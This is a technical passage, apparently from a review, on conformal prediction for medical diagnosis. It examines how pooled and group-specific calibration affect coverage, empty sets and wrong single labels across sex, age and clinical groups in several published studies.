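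Choosing groups by their calibration scores normally breaks the guarantee, as it does with age bands. *Conformal Classification with Equalized Coverage for Adaptively Selected Groups*, by Yanfei Zhou and Matteo Sesia, gives a method that avoids this, called adaptively fair conformal prediction (AFCP). The hospital names some attributes, such as sex, age band and diabetes, and the method selects at most one of them for each new patient:

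1. Assume for the moment that the new patient has a particular diagnosis, and add her to the calibration set.
2. For each patient in this enlarged set, build a prediction set from all the others and record whether it misses the patient's label.
3. Find the worst miss rate for each attribute, for instance the higher of the rates for women and men.
4. If the highest of these rates is significantly above the error level, pick that attribute. Otherwise pick none.
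5. Repeat for every possible diagnosis. The attribute counts as selected only if all the diagnoses lead to the same choice.

The final set is the union of the pooled prediction set and the sets calibrated on patients who share the new patient's value for the selected attributes. If sex is selected every time, the 72-year-old's set contains every label that the pooled threshold or the women's threshold would include.

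Zhou and Sesia prove that coverage is at least 90% given the patient's value of the selected attribute. The guarantee is exact, but AFCP uses the data to select the attribute. A hospital therefore cannot use it to promise 90% coverage to patients with diabetes, because AFCP may select sex or no attribute. In a simulated diagnosis task with six diseases, the classifier did worse for a group that made up 10% of patients. AFCP restored coverage in this group with sets not much larger than the pooled ones. But when the sample was small, it often selected no attribute, and coverage in the group then fell slightly below the target.

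The search also counts misses among all members of a group, sick or healthy. In the earlier example, where 2% of women and 20% of men have the disease, it would detect the low coverage among men, but half of the sick women would still have a prediction set without "disease". Zhou and Sesia describe an extension that also conditions on the true diagnosis.

### When nobody recorded the group

AFCP needs a record of each attribute it might select, which hospitals do not always have. If a hospital can estimate the probability that a patient belongs to a group, *Kandinsky Conformal Prediction* allows fractional membership, so a patient can count as 70% in the group. The coverage guarantee then applies to a weighted average over patients. This average equals coverage among the actual members only if the estimated probabilities are right and membership gives no further information about the diagnosis.

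Zhong, Tai and colleagues (2026), in *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability*, use no group labels at all. Their method groups patients by how their scores behave. It learns a few typical distributions of scores, $F_1, \dots, F_K$, and assigns each patient a mixture of them based on her features:

$$\hat F(s \mid x) = \sum_{k=1}^{K} w_k(x)\, F_k(s) .$$

The method estimates how scores are distributed among patients similar to a given patient. It replaces each score with its percentile in this distribution, then applies a single pooled threshold to the percentiles. A score of 0.5 might be at the 95th percentile among patients who are easy to classify and at the 70th among patients who are hard to classify, so the same threshold can exclude a label for the first group and keep it for the second.

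If the estimate were perfect, percentiles would have the same distribution in every group, and one threshold would cover all groups equally. No finite sample can ensure this, so the proof gives 90% coverage overall but only

$$P(Y \in C(X) \mid X \in G) \;\ge\; 1-\alpha-\Delta_G$$

for a group, where $\Delta_G$ is the largest difference between the cumulative distributions of percentiles in the group and among all patients. The bound is correct, but a hospital cannot calculate $\Delta_G$ without knowing who belongs to the group. In practice, then, coverage within groups is only observed, and observing it takes a sample of patients with recorded attributes and known diagnoses. Nor can the method separate patients whose inputs are the same. A woman and a man with identical features get identical sets, even if their risks differ.

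The main clinical test used MIMIC-IV, a public database of hospital records. The task was to predict whether a patient would enter intensive care within 4 hours of admission, between 4 and 12 hours after it, or later or never. Zhong, Tai and colleagues checked coverage by race, sex and type of insurance. Their coverage gap is the average amount by which a group's coverage is above or below the 90% target. The table shows the gap in percentage points and the average number of labels per set, out of three.

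| Method | Gap, 2,000 records | Labels, 2,000 records | Gap, all records | Labels, all records |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled calibration | 34.4 | 1.07 | 27.1 | 1.23 |
| Largest threshold among the three attributes | 11.0 | 1.56 | 8.0 | 1.26 |
| Separate threshold for every combination | 10.0 | 3.00 | 19.7 | 2.80 |
| AFCP | 3.9 | 1.40 | not run | not run |
| FaReG | 4.1 | 1.60 | 0.5 | 1.17 |
| Stochastic Grouping | 3.3 | 1.06 | 0.8 | 1.11 |

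FaReG, another recent method, searches for poorly covered groups in a learned representation of the data. AFCP was too slow to run 20 times on all records. In these results, Stochastic Grouping has the smallest prediction sets and, with 2,000 records, also the smallest gap.

The gap counts coverage above the target as a failure. With 2,000 records, separate thresholds for every combination gave everyone all three labels, which is useless because it rules out none of them. Coverage was equal across groups, at 100%, but this counts as a gap of 10 points.

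Some of the results for the simpler methods are also hard to believe. Overall coverage under pooled calibration varied between runs with a standard deviation of 10.6 points, even with all records, whereas calibrating on just nine patients would give 9 points. Stochastic Grouping also applies a single pooled threshold, but its standard deviation was 0.07 points. The two should have been similar, because without ties the spread does not depend on the score. Separate thresholds for every combination guarantee at least 90% coverage in each, so their gap should not be much above 10 points, yet it was 19.7. Something other than the choice of calibration method probably lowered these results, so the improvement from 27.1 to 0.8 points is likely to be exaggerated. The classifier's inputs also included the type of insurance, so the method had access to one of the three supposedly unrecorded attributes.

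Two further tests by Zhong, Tai and colleagues gave results that look more plausible and show much smaller benefits. On HAM10000, a collection of about 10,000 skin images, the gap across combinations of attributes such as sex, age and lesion site was 7.3 points with pooled calibration and 6.0 with Stochastic Grouping, and the prediction sets were almost the same size. With AFCP the gap was 6.2 points, but the sets were larger. On chest X-rays the gap was 1.24 points with pooled calibration and 1.21 with Stochastic Grouping, a difference far smaller than the variation between runs.

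## What empty and single-label sets say about a group

When coverage in a group is 90%, 10% of its patients get a prediction set that leaves out their true diagnosis. Some of these sets are empty, so a clinician can see that they give no answer. Others contain a single wrong diagnosis and look just like correct single-label sets. Two groups with the same coverage can differ greatly in how many patients get each kind of set.

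### How a group's errors divide

With two possible diagnoses, every error is either an empty set or a single-label set with the wrong label. For a group $G$, let $e_G$ be the share of patients with an empty set, $s_G$ the share with a single label and $w_G$ the share with a wrong single label. The group's error rate is then

$$\text{err}_G = e_G + w_G, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{w_G}{s_G} = \frac{\text{err}_G - e_G}{s_G} .$$

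The last fraction is the share of single-label sets that are wrong, which matters most to a clinician who acts on those sets. Suppose two groups of 1,000 patients both have an error rate of 10%.

| Group | Two-label sets | Empty sets | Correct single labels | Wrong single labels | Share of single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 600 | 0 | 300 | 100 | 25% |
| Second | 0 | 90 | 900 | 10 | 1.1% |

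Hallberg Szabadváry, Löfström and colleagues (2025), in *Classification with Reject Option*, prove this formula and correct several earlier papers that used other versions of it. They also apply it to groups defined by sex or age, with Alzheimer's disease as the example. A clinic can count the empty and single-label sets among women before their diagnoses are known. Substituting the error level $\alpha$ for the unknown error rate then gives an estimate of how many single labels are wrong. The clinic can't do the same for the group of sick patients, because it can't tell which empty sets belong to them until the diagnoses are known.

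The estimate is accurate only if the group's error rate is close to $\alpha$. With 100 calibration patients in the first group, we can say with 95% confidence only that the error rate is at most about 15%, and at that rate the share of wrong single labels could be 37.5% instead of 25%. The estimate can also be negative. If 110 of 1,000 patients got empty sets at a 10% error level, the formula would give −10/890. Every empty set is an error, so the error rate among the 1,000 patients would be at least 11%.

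A clinic can calibrate at a stricter level so that the error rate stays below 10% in 95% of calibrations. The upper limit on the share of single labels that are wrong is then $(10\% - e_G)/s_G$. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues use the stricter level in place of 10% in this formula, which makes the limit too low. With 1,000 calibration patients, their method calibrates at 6.1% to guarantee 10%. If half the patients got single labels and none got empty sets, their limit would be 12%, while the correct one is 20%. The actual error rate is about 6.1% on average, so the share of wrong single labels would exceed 12% in roughly half of all calibrations.

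*Conformal Tradeoffs* recommends counting all eight combinations of prediction set and true diagnosis in diagnosed patients who were not used for calibration, because the same error level can produce different mixes of empty sets and wrong single labels, depending on the patients. In a small group, these counts give imprecise estimates. If 20 of 80 single labels are wrong, the 95% confidence interval for the true share of wrong labels runs from about 16% to 36%.

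### Why a group gets empty sets or two-label sets, but not both

The two groups in the table have no kind of uninformative set in common, and this is no accident. The earlier rule that one threshold can produce empty sets or two-label sets, but not both, also holds when each label has its own threshold. Let $t_d$ and $t_h$ be the lowest probabilities at which "disease" and "healthy" enter a set. Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman (2016), in *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels*, compare their sum with 1:

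- If a patient gets both labels, the probabilities reach both thresholds. They add up to 1, so $t_d + t_h \le 1$.
- If a patient gets an empty set, both probabilities fall short. Then $t_d + t_h > 1$.

The same two thresholds cannot satisfy both conditions.

Vovk derives the same result for label-conditional predictors from the ROC curve, which shows how a test's false positives and false negatives trade off as its cut-off moves. If the cut-off is a new patient's predicted risk, the false positive rate is the share of healthy calibration patients at or above that risk. This is her p-value for "healthy", apart from the usual adjustment for counting her. The false negative rate is the share of sick calibration patients at or below that risk, which is her p-value for "disease" with the same adjustment. Every patient's pair of p-values therefore lies on one curve, which the calibration set determines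 in advance.

If some cut-off keeps both error rates at or below $\alpha$, patients near that cut-off can get empty sets and nobody gets both labels. If every cut-off leaves at least one error rate above $\alpha$, nobody gets an empty set. So empty sets appear when the classifier is more accurate than the error level requires, and two-label sets appear when it is less accurate.

Published averages can make it look as if empty and two-label sets occur together. Over Vovk's 100 runs on the spam data with a threshold for each label, 1.68% of sets had two labels and 0.15% were empty, but no single run had both kinds. One run had 4.2% two-label sets and no empty ones, while another had 1.0% empty sets and no two-label ones.

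Calibrating women and men separately gives each group its own thresholds, so the two groups can end up on different sides. This happens in the earlier model with 2% prevalence in women and 20% in men, if the classifier uses sex and the hospital calibrates by sex. Coverage is 90% in both groups.

| Group | Empty sets | Two-label sets | Share of single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 9.5% | 0% | 0.6% |
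| Men | 0% | 2.5% | 10.3% |

A hospital that monitored only two-label sets would conclude that the classifier was never unsure about a woman.

### How many empty sets the error level forces

An ordinary classifier gives each patient the label with the higher probability. Let $b_G$ be its error rate in the group. If the group has a single threshold and some of its sets are empty, a label needs a probability above 50% to be included. Every single-label set then contains the likelier label, so whenever a single label is wrong, the ordinary classifier is wrong too. This means that $w_G \le b_G$, and hence

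$$e_G \;\ge\; \text{err}_G - b_G .$$

If the threshold admits labels at 50% or less, the group's error rate is at most $b_G$ and the bound is zero or negative, so it still holds.

Prevalence gives a rougher version of this bound. When fewer than half of a group are sick, answering "healthy" for everyone is wrong only for the sick, so any classifier that does at least as well has $b_G \le \pi_G$. At a 10% error rate and a prevalence of 2%, at least 8% of women must get an empty set. Osteoporosis affects 4.4% of men and 19.6% of women aged 50 and over, so calibrating each sex separately at 10% would give empty sets to at least 5.6% of men, while the bound would not require any for women. In the heart attack survey, answering "no" for everyone would also be wrong less often than the 10% allowed.

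Patients with empty sets need not be unusual. Because the threshold is set by ranking scores, about 10% of the group's prediction sets miss the true label. If the classifier makes fewer mistakes than that, empty sets make up the difference. Calibrating by label avoids the prevalence bound, because the many healthy patients no longer set the threshold for "disease". In the earlier example, which calibrated by sex and label together, 136 of 1,000 women got both labels and none got an empty set.

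In *Conformal Bayesian Computation*, Fong and Holmes (2021) classified 569 breast tumours as malignant or benign from measurements of cell nuclei, with a target coverage of only 80%. Before conformal calibration, their model's sets contained the true diagnosis 99.0% of the time and had 1.06 labels on average. Afterwards, coverage was 81.2% and the average was 0.81 labels. Average set size minus coverage is the average number of wrong labels per set, which was practically zero after calibration. Nearly every set therefore contained either the correct label alone or no label, and about 19% were empty.

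*Deep Weighted Averaging Classifiers* (2018) discusses almost exactly this outcome as a hypothetical, noting that 20% empty sets at a 20% error level would strongly suggest that most of the remaining predictions are correct. The paper says this would be unusual in practice, but an accurate classifier and a high error level are enough to produce it.

*Uncertainty Sets for Image Classifiers using Conformal Prediction* (2020) points out that, with a perfect classifier, the ideal procedure for exact object-conditional coverage would give the correct label with probability $1-\alpha$ and an empty set otherwise, even though nothing about the case is uncertain. It suggests requiring the target coverage at every set size instead. With two possible diagnoses and a 90% target, this would rule out empty sets and require nine in ten single-label sets to be correct, but only 75% are correct in the first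 group above.

### Does an empty set mean an unfamiliar patient?

Many papers interpret an empty set as a warning that the case is unlike the training data. *Reliable Hierarchical Operating System Fingerprinting via Conformal Prediction* (2026), a computer security paper, lists this and high uncertainty as the general meanings of an empty set. *Conformal prediction enables disease course prediction and allows individualized diagnostic uncertainty*, the multiple sclerosis study, also attributes empty sets to input that differs from the training data. Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues call an empty set a "novelty rejection" and a two-label set an "ambiguity rejection".

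With scores built from two probabilities, it is mostly wrong to call an empty set a sign of "novelty". Empty sets go to the patients whose probabilities are closest to 50%. These patients lie close to the boundary between the diagnoses, which is how Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues describe ambiguity. An unfamiliar patient may lie far from that boundary, because a classifier can give 99% to a diagnosis for someone unlike anyone in its training data. Two of the chronic kidney disease models described earlier gave at least 99% of patients from a new dataset a single label, and most of those labels were wrong.

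A low $\alpha$ can make empty sets impossible, even for patients with very unusual data. The more likely of the two labels always has a score of 0.5 or less. With one threshold per group, its p-value is therefore at least the share of the group's calibration patients with scores of 0.5 or more, which is roughly the ordinary classifier's error rate in that group. If $\alpha$ is below that share, no patient in the group can get an empty set. A hospital that sees no empty sets therefore cannot conclude that all its patients are typical.

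Reading an empty set as a sign that the patient resembles neither group makes more sense when the score measures resemblance to each diagnosis separately. In one experiment, Hallberg Szabadváry and colleagues scored each case by its distance to the nearest training case with the same label. A patient far from all the sick and all the healthy gets a high score for both labels, so both can be ruled out. These scores do not add up to one, so empty and two-label sets can occur together. Single-label sets never made up more than about 40% of the output in that experiment, which suggests that empty and two-label sets did occur together.

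Even with a score of this kind, one empty set is weak evidence that a patient is unusual, because up to a share $\alpha$ of ordinary patients can get one. Sadinle and colleagues list three causes of empty sets: a large permitted error, diagnoses that are easy to tell apart, and true anomalies. Only the last concerns the individual patient. The larger p-value, known as credibility, helps to distinguish these causes. At a 10% error level, patients with credibilities of 8% and 0.1% both get an empty set, but at 1% only the second does. This is one reason to follow Vovk's advice to look at several error levels instead of fixing one.

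### What happens when software fills empty sets

Developers often replace empty sets because they are awkward to show to a clinician. One convention, which the Parkinsonian study follows, is to use the more likely label. Sadinle and colleagues show that, with two diagnoses, this fills every empty set while adding as few labels as possible. But they object that it hides why the sets were empty, which may be because the diagnoses are easy enough to separate to allow a higher coverage target.

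In *Toward uncertainty-aware clinical decision support for treatment response prediction in metastatic NSCLC*, Yaseen, Hippe and colleagues (2026) predicted whether 27 people with lung cancer would respond to treatment, with a coverage target of 80%. They instead replaced every empty set with both labels, so that it counted as ambiguous.

The two conventions treat patients very differently. The table applies them to the women in the model above, where 20 of every 1,000 are sick.

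| Treatment of empty sets | Coverage of women | Sick women with "disease" in their set (of 20) | Women with both labels (of 1,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left empty | 90.0% | 0.1 | 0 |
| Likelier label | 98.2% | 3.4 | 0 |
| Both labels | 99.5% | 14.6 | 95 |

About 14 of the 20 sick women have an empty set before any sets are filled. Among women with an empty set, 15% are sick, compared with 2% of all women and 0.6% of those with a single label. An empty set therefore signals raised risk in this group, and the clinic should refer these women to a clinician. If it instead filled their sets with the more likely label, most of the sick women among them would be told they are healthy.

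Anyone who does not know that empty sets were replaced will also misestimate the share of single labels that are wrong. In the second group of the first table, replacing the 90 empty sets with two-label sets would leave the true share at 1.1%, but someone who applied the formula with an error level of 10% and no empty sets would get 10/91, or 11%.

### Single labels in the Swedish multiple sclerosis study

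The multiple sclerosis study provides an example with real patients. The disease usually begins in a relapsing form, with relapses followed by recoveries, and may later change to a progressive form, with steady decline. Neurologists typically recognise this change about three years late. The researchers trained a classifier on a Swedish registry to predict which form a patient had from the record of each hospital visit. They computed a separate threshold for each form and tested on 28,323 visits by 3,595 patients.

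In the paper's main results, no set was empty at any of the three confidence levels, so every error was a wrong single label. The last three columns are calculated from the published counts.

| Confidence | Wrong single labels | Two-label sets | Share of all single labels that are wrong | Share of "relapsing" labels that are wrong | Share of "progressive" labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
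| 93% | 2,073 | 150 | 7.4% | 2.0% | 20.5% |
| 95% | 1,437 | 1,419 | 5.3% | 1.4% | 16.0% |
| 99% | 382 | 5,001 | 1.6% | 0.4% | 6.4% |

The researchers did most of their analysis at the 93% confidence level, where the share of single labels was highest. At that point, a predictor of this kind gives very few two-label sets and no empty ones. It behaved almost like an ordinary classifier, giving 99.5% of visits a single label. Raising the level to 99% added 4,851 two-label sets and removed 1,691 errors, so about a third of the newly deferred visits would otherwise have had a wrong label.

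At 93% confidence, one in five "progressive" labels was wrong, even though the error rate was about 7% overall and 5.8% among progressive visits. Relapsing visits were three times as common, so a similar error rate among them produced many false "progressive" labels. Label-conditional coverage does not control how often a predicted label is correct.

The paper's column headings for these figures do not match the counts below them. The headings give 18,525 relapsing and 9,798 progressive visits, but the counts add up to 21,388 and 6,935. The headings seem to be based on the patient's final diagnosis, and the counts on the diagnosis at the time of the visit. If so, the 2,863 visits that differ took place before the patient's disease was recorded as progressive. The paper's percentages use the column sums and are correct.

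Over half of the "progressive" labels counted as wrong came from 118 patients. For 83% of these patients, the classifier assigned the label before the registry recorded progression. Given the usual delay in diagnosis, these labels may often have been correct.

The wrong "relapsing" labels were also concentrated, with 40 patients accounting for 55% of them. In 38 of these patients, the classifier detected progression later than the registry recorded it. These patients were generally under 40 or only mildly disabled, which is less typical of progressive disease. At progressive patients' final visits, 2.4% of the sets contained only "relapsing", compared with about 6.5% at their earlier progressive visits. The 5.8% error rate among progressive visits therefore probably understates the risk of a wrong label for a young patient whose disease has just begun to progress.

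Calibrating young progressive patients separately would be difficult even with a national registry. The calibration set contained 253 patients with progressive disease, with an average age of 57 and a standard deviation of 11 years. If their ages roughly follow a bell curve, about 15 were under 40, barely more than the 14 needed to rule out any label at a 93% threshold.

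## What diagnostic studies measured by sex and age

The heart attack study by Bin Tareaf and colleagues had more than 440,000 respondents, enough to measure coverage by sex and age very precisely. Its prediction sets had a coverage target of 90% and used one threshold for everyone. They covered 94% of women and 86% of men, and coverage fell from 99% among people aged 18 to 39 to 82% among those aged 60 and over. Smaller studies of other diseases found narrower gaps or none, partly because of how they calibrated and how few patients they tested.

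### Heart attacks in a national health survey

The data come from the 2022 round of the Behavioral Risk Factor Surveillance System, an annual American telephone survey. Of the 442,067 respondents, 25,108 reported a past heart attack. The models had to identify them from 37 other answers, including age, sex, weight, smoking and general health. The researchers left out two answers, one about earlier diagnoses of angina or coronary heart disease and one about chest scans, because these often follow from heart disease that doctors have already found. Without them, the area under the ROC curve fell from about 0.89 to 0.84. This area is the chance that a model assigns a higher risk to a random person who has had a heart attack than to a random person who has not.

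The researchers trained ten classifiers on 60% of the respondents, used 20% for tuning and tested on the remaining 20%, about 88,000 people, repeating this for five random splits. They report coverage for three of the classifiers: an explainable boosting machine, which adds up contributions from single features and pairs of features; XGBoost, which combines many decision trees; and TabICL, which is pretrained to make predictions from tables. With pooled calibration, each group's coverage differed by at most 0.2 percentage points between the three classifiers, and its standard deviation across splits was at most 0.3 points. The gaps of 8 points between the sexes and 17 points between the youngest and the oldest are therefore too large to be explained by chance.

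The table gives the rates for the explainable boosting machine, first with pooled calibration and then with a separate threshold for each combination of sex and age band. The last column can be calculated from the others.

| Group | Coverage | Two-label sets | Empty sets | Share of single labels that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 93.9% → 90.0% | 36.2% → 29.4% | 0% → 2.1% | 10% → 12% |
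| Men | 85.6% → 90.0% | 37.8% → 43.0% | 0% → 2.4% | 23% → 14% |
| Aged 18–39 | 99.3% → 90.1% | 3.5% → 0% | 0% → 9.5% | 0.8% → 0.5% |
| Aged 40–59 | 95.4% → 89.7% | 29.5% → 9.2% | 0% → 0% | 7% → 11% |
| Aged 60 and over | 81.8% → 90.1% | 58.6% → 71.2% | 0% → 0% | 44% → 34% |

The published figures are consistent. In the oldest group, the prediction sets from pooled calibration missed the true answer for 18.2% of people. None of these people had an empty set, and a set with both labels always contains the true answer, so all the errors were among the 41.4% of the group with a single label. Dividing 18.2 by 41.4 gives 44%, the share of wrong single labels that the paper reports.

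Pooled calibration gave both labels to almost the same share of women and men, but its single-label predictions were wrong more than twice as often for men. The deferral rate would not have revealed this gap.

Heart attacks are more common among men and older people, but this cannot account for all the errors in the oldest group. The published rates imply that about 47% of respondents were 60 or over. Even if all the reported heart attacks had been in this group, only 12.1% of its members would have had one, while the prediction sets missed the true answer for 18.2%. At least a third of the errors were therefore for people who had not had a heart attack but whose sets contained only "heart attack".

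The extra weight on heart attacks in training probably caused many of these false alarms, and it also explains much of the deferral. An unweighted classifier should be wrong for at most 5.68% of respondents, so at a 10% error level a pooled threshold would produce empty sets instead of two-label sets. TabICL had no such weights, so with pooled calibration it should have deferred nobody, though its coverage in each group was almost the same as that of the other two classifiers. The researchers report deferral only for the explainable boosting machine.

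The 58.6% deferral rate among older people is therefore partly the result of weighting the classifier in training. The weighting has a benefit, because an unweighted classifier would seldom include "heart attack" in the prediction set of someone who had had one. The study does not report coverage separately for people with and without a heart attack, so the size of this benefit is unknown.

### What separate calibration cost

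Calibrating by sex alone brought coverage to 90% for both women and men but barely changed it within age groups. Coverage was still 99% in the youngest group and 82% in the oldest. Only calibrating by sex and age together brought it to about 90% in all five groups in the table.

The researchers describe two drawbacks of this repair. In the oldest group, the deferral rate rose from 58.6% to 71.2%. In the youngest, 9.5% of people got an empty set, whereas none did under pooled calibration. Past heart attacks are so rare under 40 that a 10% error rate is hard to reach without empty sets. Empty sets make up nearly all of the youngest group's errors, since fewer than 0.5% of the group got a wrong single label.

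Separate calibration mostly moved deferrals from middle-aged to older respondents. The middle-aged group's deferral rate fell from 29.5% to 9.2%, so the rate across all respondents stayed at about 36% or 37%.

Separate calibration raised coverage to 90% for people over 60, mainly by giving more of them both labels. It did little to make single labels more reliable. Only 28.8% of this group got a single label, and about a third of those labels were wrong.

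### The hybrid policy

Bin Tareaf and colleagues therefore tried a hybrid that keeps the pooled threshold for people under 40 and uses separate thresholds by sex and age for everyone else. Coverage in the youngest group stays at 99.3%, with no empty sets, and the two older groups have the same rates as with fully separate calibration. Coverage is 92.0% for women and 92.3% for men.

The researchers report that the hybrid beat both other policies under every utility weighting they examined, where a weighting sets the relative penalties for errors and deferrals. They do not list the weightings, but readers can roughly check the result using the published rates. The table below is based on the assumption that 53% of respondents were women, the share at which pooled coverage averages 90%.

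| Policy | Coverage | Two-label sets | Empty sets | Wrong single labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled | 90.0% | 37.0% | 0% | 10.0% |
| Separate by sex and age | 90.0% | 35.8% | 2.2% | 7.8% |
| Hybrid | 92.1% | 36.6% | 0% | 7.9% |

The hybrid produces fewer wrong labels and slightly fewer deferrals than pooled calibration, so it is better under any sensible weighting of the two. The comparison with separate calibration is closer, and the two policies differ only for people under 40. Among 1,000 people in that age group, separate calibration gives 95 an empty set and about 4 or 5 a wrong label. The hybrid gives 35 both labels and about 7 a wrong label.

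If a clinician has to review every patient with an empty or two-label set, the hybrid saves 60 reviews per 1,000 young people but adds about three wrong labels. Separate calibration is better for anyone who considers a wrong label more than about 20 times as bad as an unnecessary review. That view is not extreme for a disease that is dangerous to miss, so the hybrid's advantage depends on which weightings the researchers tried.

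The hybrid resembles a safeguard that gives each group the larger of its own threshold and the pooled one. Like the hybrid, that safeguard would have kept the youngest group at the pooled threshold. But it would probably also have kept many people aged 40 to 59 at that threshold, and so kept many of their unnecessary deferrals. The hybrid lowers coverage for people aged 40 to 59 from 95% to the target and defers far fewer of them.

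The researchers also applied their models, without retraining, to 430,755 respondents from the 2023 survey. The models ranked people by risk almost as well as before, and the researchers take this as a sign that the conformal guarantee is robust from one year to the next. But they give no coverage figures for 2023, and coverage can change even when a model still ranks people by risk equally well.

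### Groups whose future is harder to forecast

*When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair?*, an Alzheimer's audit by Zhong and colleagues, examines models that forecast biomarkers, such as brain measurements and memory test scores, 12, 24 and 48 months after a first visit. Prevalence does not directly affect coverage here because the models do not predict diagnoses. They output a range for each biomarker, so there are no empty or two-label sets, and a visit counts as covered only if every measured value lies within its range. Coverage can still fall short in a group because some patients' biomarkers are harder to forecast than others'.

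The audit includes 400 people from the Alzheimer's Disease Neuroimaging Initiative (ADNI), a long-running North American study, and 658 from another study, OASIS-3. For each of nine attributes, the researchers measured coverage in the group they had named in advance as high-risk, such as people aged 80 and over. They expected neither sex to be at higher risk and measured coverage in men. The table gives results for one of their two forecasting models at a 90% coverage target.

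| Group | Test visits | Pooled | Separate | Full repair |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men, ADNI | 277 | 90.6% | 92.4% | 91.0% |
| Men, OASIS-3 | 695 | 87.6% | 91.5% | 90.2% |
| Aged 80 and over, ADNI | 103 | 85.4% | 89.3% | 93.2% |
| Aged 80 and over, OASIS-3 | 145 | 84.8% | 83.4% | 91.7% |

With pooled calibration, coverage of the oldest group was about 5 points below the target in both studies. If all visits were independent, the 95% confidence intervals would be 77% to 91% in ADNI and 78% to 90% in OASIS-3. The true intervals are wider because one person can contribute several visits. Neither result would be convincing alone, but a real shortfall is likely because the results agree across two groups of patients.

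Zhong and colleagues trace low coverage to two mechanisms. The first, rarity, undermines separate thresholds because a group has too few calibration patients. The second, which they call tail-heaviness, affects pooled thresholds. When large forecasting errors are more common in one group than in the whole population, the pooled threshold is too low for that group, no matter how many patients are used to set it. Among the larger groups, coverage under pooled calibration was lower where the group's own threshold was higher relative to the pooled one, with a correlation of −0.83.

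Raising the coverage target from 90% to 95% makes rarity a bigger problem, because a separate threshold then needs more patients. But it also widens the pooled ranges, which helps groups with large errors. For the oldest people in OASIS-3, the higher target raised pooled coverage from 84.8% to 93.8%. Coverage with separate calibration rose only from 83.4% to 84.1%, probably because many of the thresholds were already the highest score available.

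The abstract reports that population-level ranges fell short of the required coverage in 57 of 68 combinations of group, model and target. This seems to overstate the failures of pooled calibration, because the 57 appears to include combinations where either pooled or separate calibration failed. Later in the paper, pooled calibration falls short in 44% of the high-risk groups and separate calibration in 71%.

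In the same paper, coverage with pooled calibration fell an average of 6.1 points short in groups defined by clinical risk, such as genes or severe symptoms (confidence interval 3.3 to 8.9). The average shortfall across demographic groups was zero, but that average combines a shortfall of about 5 points among people over 80 with better coverage in other groups.

### Where the repairs ran out of patients

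The full repair sets separate thresholds using enlarged calibration sets, with the pooled threshold as a minimum. It reached the target in 91% of the high-risk groups, with ranges typically 1.2 times as wide as the pooled ones. For people with pronounced dementia symptoms in ADNI, coverage rose from 82.5% to 90.0%, but their ranges became about twice as wide.

Improving coverage requires both separate thresholds for each group and larger calibration sets. For carriers of the risk gene APOE4, enlarging the calibration set without separating the groups left coverage at 86.2%, slightly lower than before. For people with pronounced symptoms, setting separate thresholds with the original small calibration sets lowered coverage to 77.5%. The regression method by Gibbs and colleagues reached almost the same coverage as the two changes combined. Its ranges were about as wide for demographic groups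 but wider for clinical ones.

The repair worked less well for people in two high-risk groups at once. Pooled calibration covered only 79% of visits by APOE4 carriers over 80. The repair raised this to 91% at the 90% target, but coverage at the 95% target was only 93%. For APOE4 carriers with pronounced symptoms, coverage rose from 64% to 86%, still short of the 90% target. Their threshold came from about 12 calibration visits, while a 95% target needs at least 19. The test sample was also small. The published percentages are consistent with a total of 22 visits, so the 86% would be 19 of 22.

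In an earlier study, *Uncertainty-Calibrated Prediction of Randomly-Timed Biomarker Trajectories with Conformal Bands*, Tassopoulou, Stamouli and colleagues (2025) forecast the volumes of two brain regions for 2,200 people from ADNI and a study of ageing in Baltimore. They grouped people by sex, race, education, diagnosis and APOE4 status. With pooled calibration, coverage fell below the 90% target in most groups, including Asian participants and people with two copies of APOE4. Calibrating each group separately brought it back to the target. The paper shows these results in a chart without exact figures. Pooled calibration met the target overall, so coverage cannot have fallen short for both women and men.

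Tassopoulou and colleagues propose future work on groups defined by several features at once, such as Black women aged 55 to 65. The results for APOE4 carriers over 80 suggest that such groups will need far more data.

### Two studies that found no shortfall

Pooled calibration does not always leave a visible coverage gap. Zhang (2026), in *Conformal Risk Prediction for Non-Alcoholic Fatty Liver Disease Using Gradient Boosting*, predicted fatty liver disease from health examinations in Guangzhou, China. Zhang set a single threshold using data from 437 people and tested it on 850 others at three centres. Coverage met the 90% target in every group. The confidence intervals below are calculated from the published counts.

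| Group | People | Coverage | 95% confidence interval | Two-label sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 487 | 91.8% | 89% to 94% | 10% |
| Women | 363 | 90.6% | 87% to 93% | 15% |
| Under 40 | 294 | 92.1% | 88% to 95% | 9% |
| Aged 40–59 | 371 | 91.1% | 88% to 94% | 12% |
| Aged 60 and over | 185 | 90.3% | 85% to 94% | 18% |

Coverage was 1.8 percentage points lower in the oldest group than in the youngest, with a confidence interval from about 7 points lower to 4 points higher. This rules out a gap of 17 points, like the one in the heart attack study, but not one of 5. The data therefore support a weaker claim than Zhang's conclusion that the guarantee holds in subgroups even without separate calibration.

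One plausible reason for a smaller gap is that neither label was rare, since 38.6% of the people in the main sample had fatty liver disease. A pooled threshold probably covered people with and without the disease at similar rates, so differences in prevalence between groups would have little effect on each group's coverage. Zhang reports neither prevalence by sex and age nor coverage by diagnosis, so readers cannot check this explanation from the paper.

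Some of the other figures vary less than expected by chance. Zhang repeated the calibration 1,000 times, and coverage averaged 91.3%, never falling below 90%. With 437 calibration patients, the Beta distribution gives a standard deviation of about 1.3 points, so coverage should have fallen below 90% in roughly one calibration in seven. Zhang treats the result as confirmation of the theoretical lower limit, but that limit applies only to the average over calibrations. Across ten complete repetitions with new random splits, the standard deviation was only 0.6 points, although the random choice of calibration and test patients should have produced almost 2. Until someone explains these figures, the study is weak evidence that pooled calibration is safe.

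The second null result comes from *Calibrated Alzheimer's Conversion Risk in Mild Cognitive Impairment* (Bondade, 2026), which predicted who, among people with mild memory problems, would develop dementia within four years. It fitted the model and set its thresholds on 330 people in the first phase of ADNI, then tested the model on 411 people from later phases. Coverage was above the 90% target for both sexes, at 96.5% for men and 96.8% for women.

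Coverage was well above the target for both sexes. Overall coverage was 96.9%, so the prediction sets missed the outcome for only about 13 of the 411 people, far too few to compare the sexes closely. If the test group had the same mix of sexes as the whole study, the confidence interval for the difference in coverage between the sexes would be about 3.5 percentage points either way. A drawback of the high coverage was that 38.1% of people got both labels.

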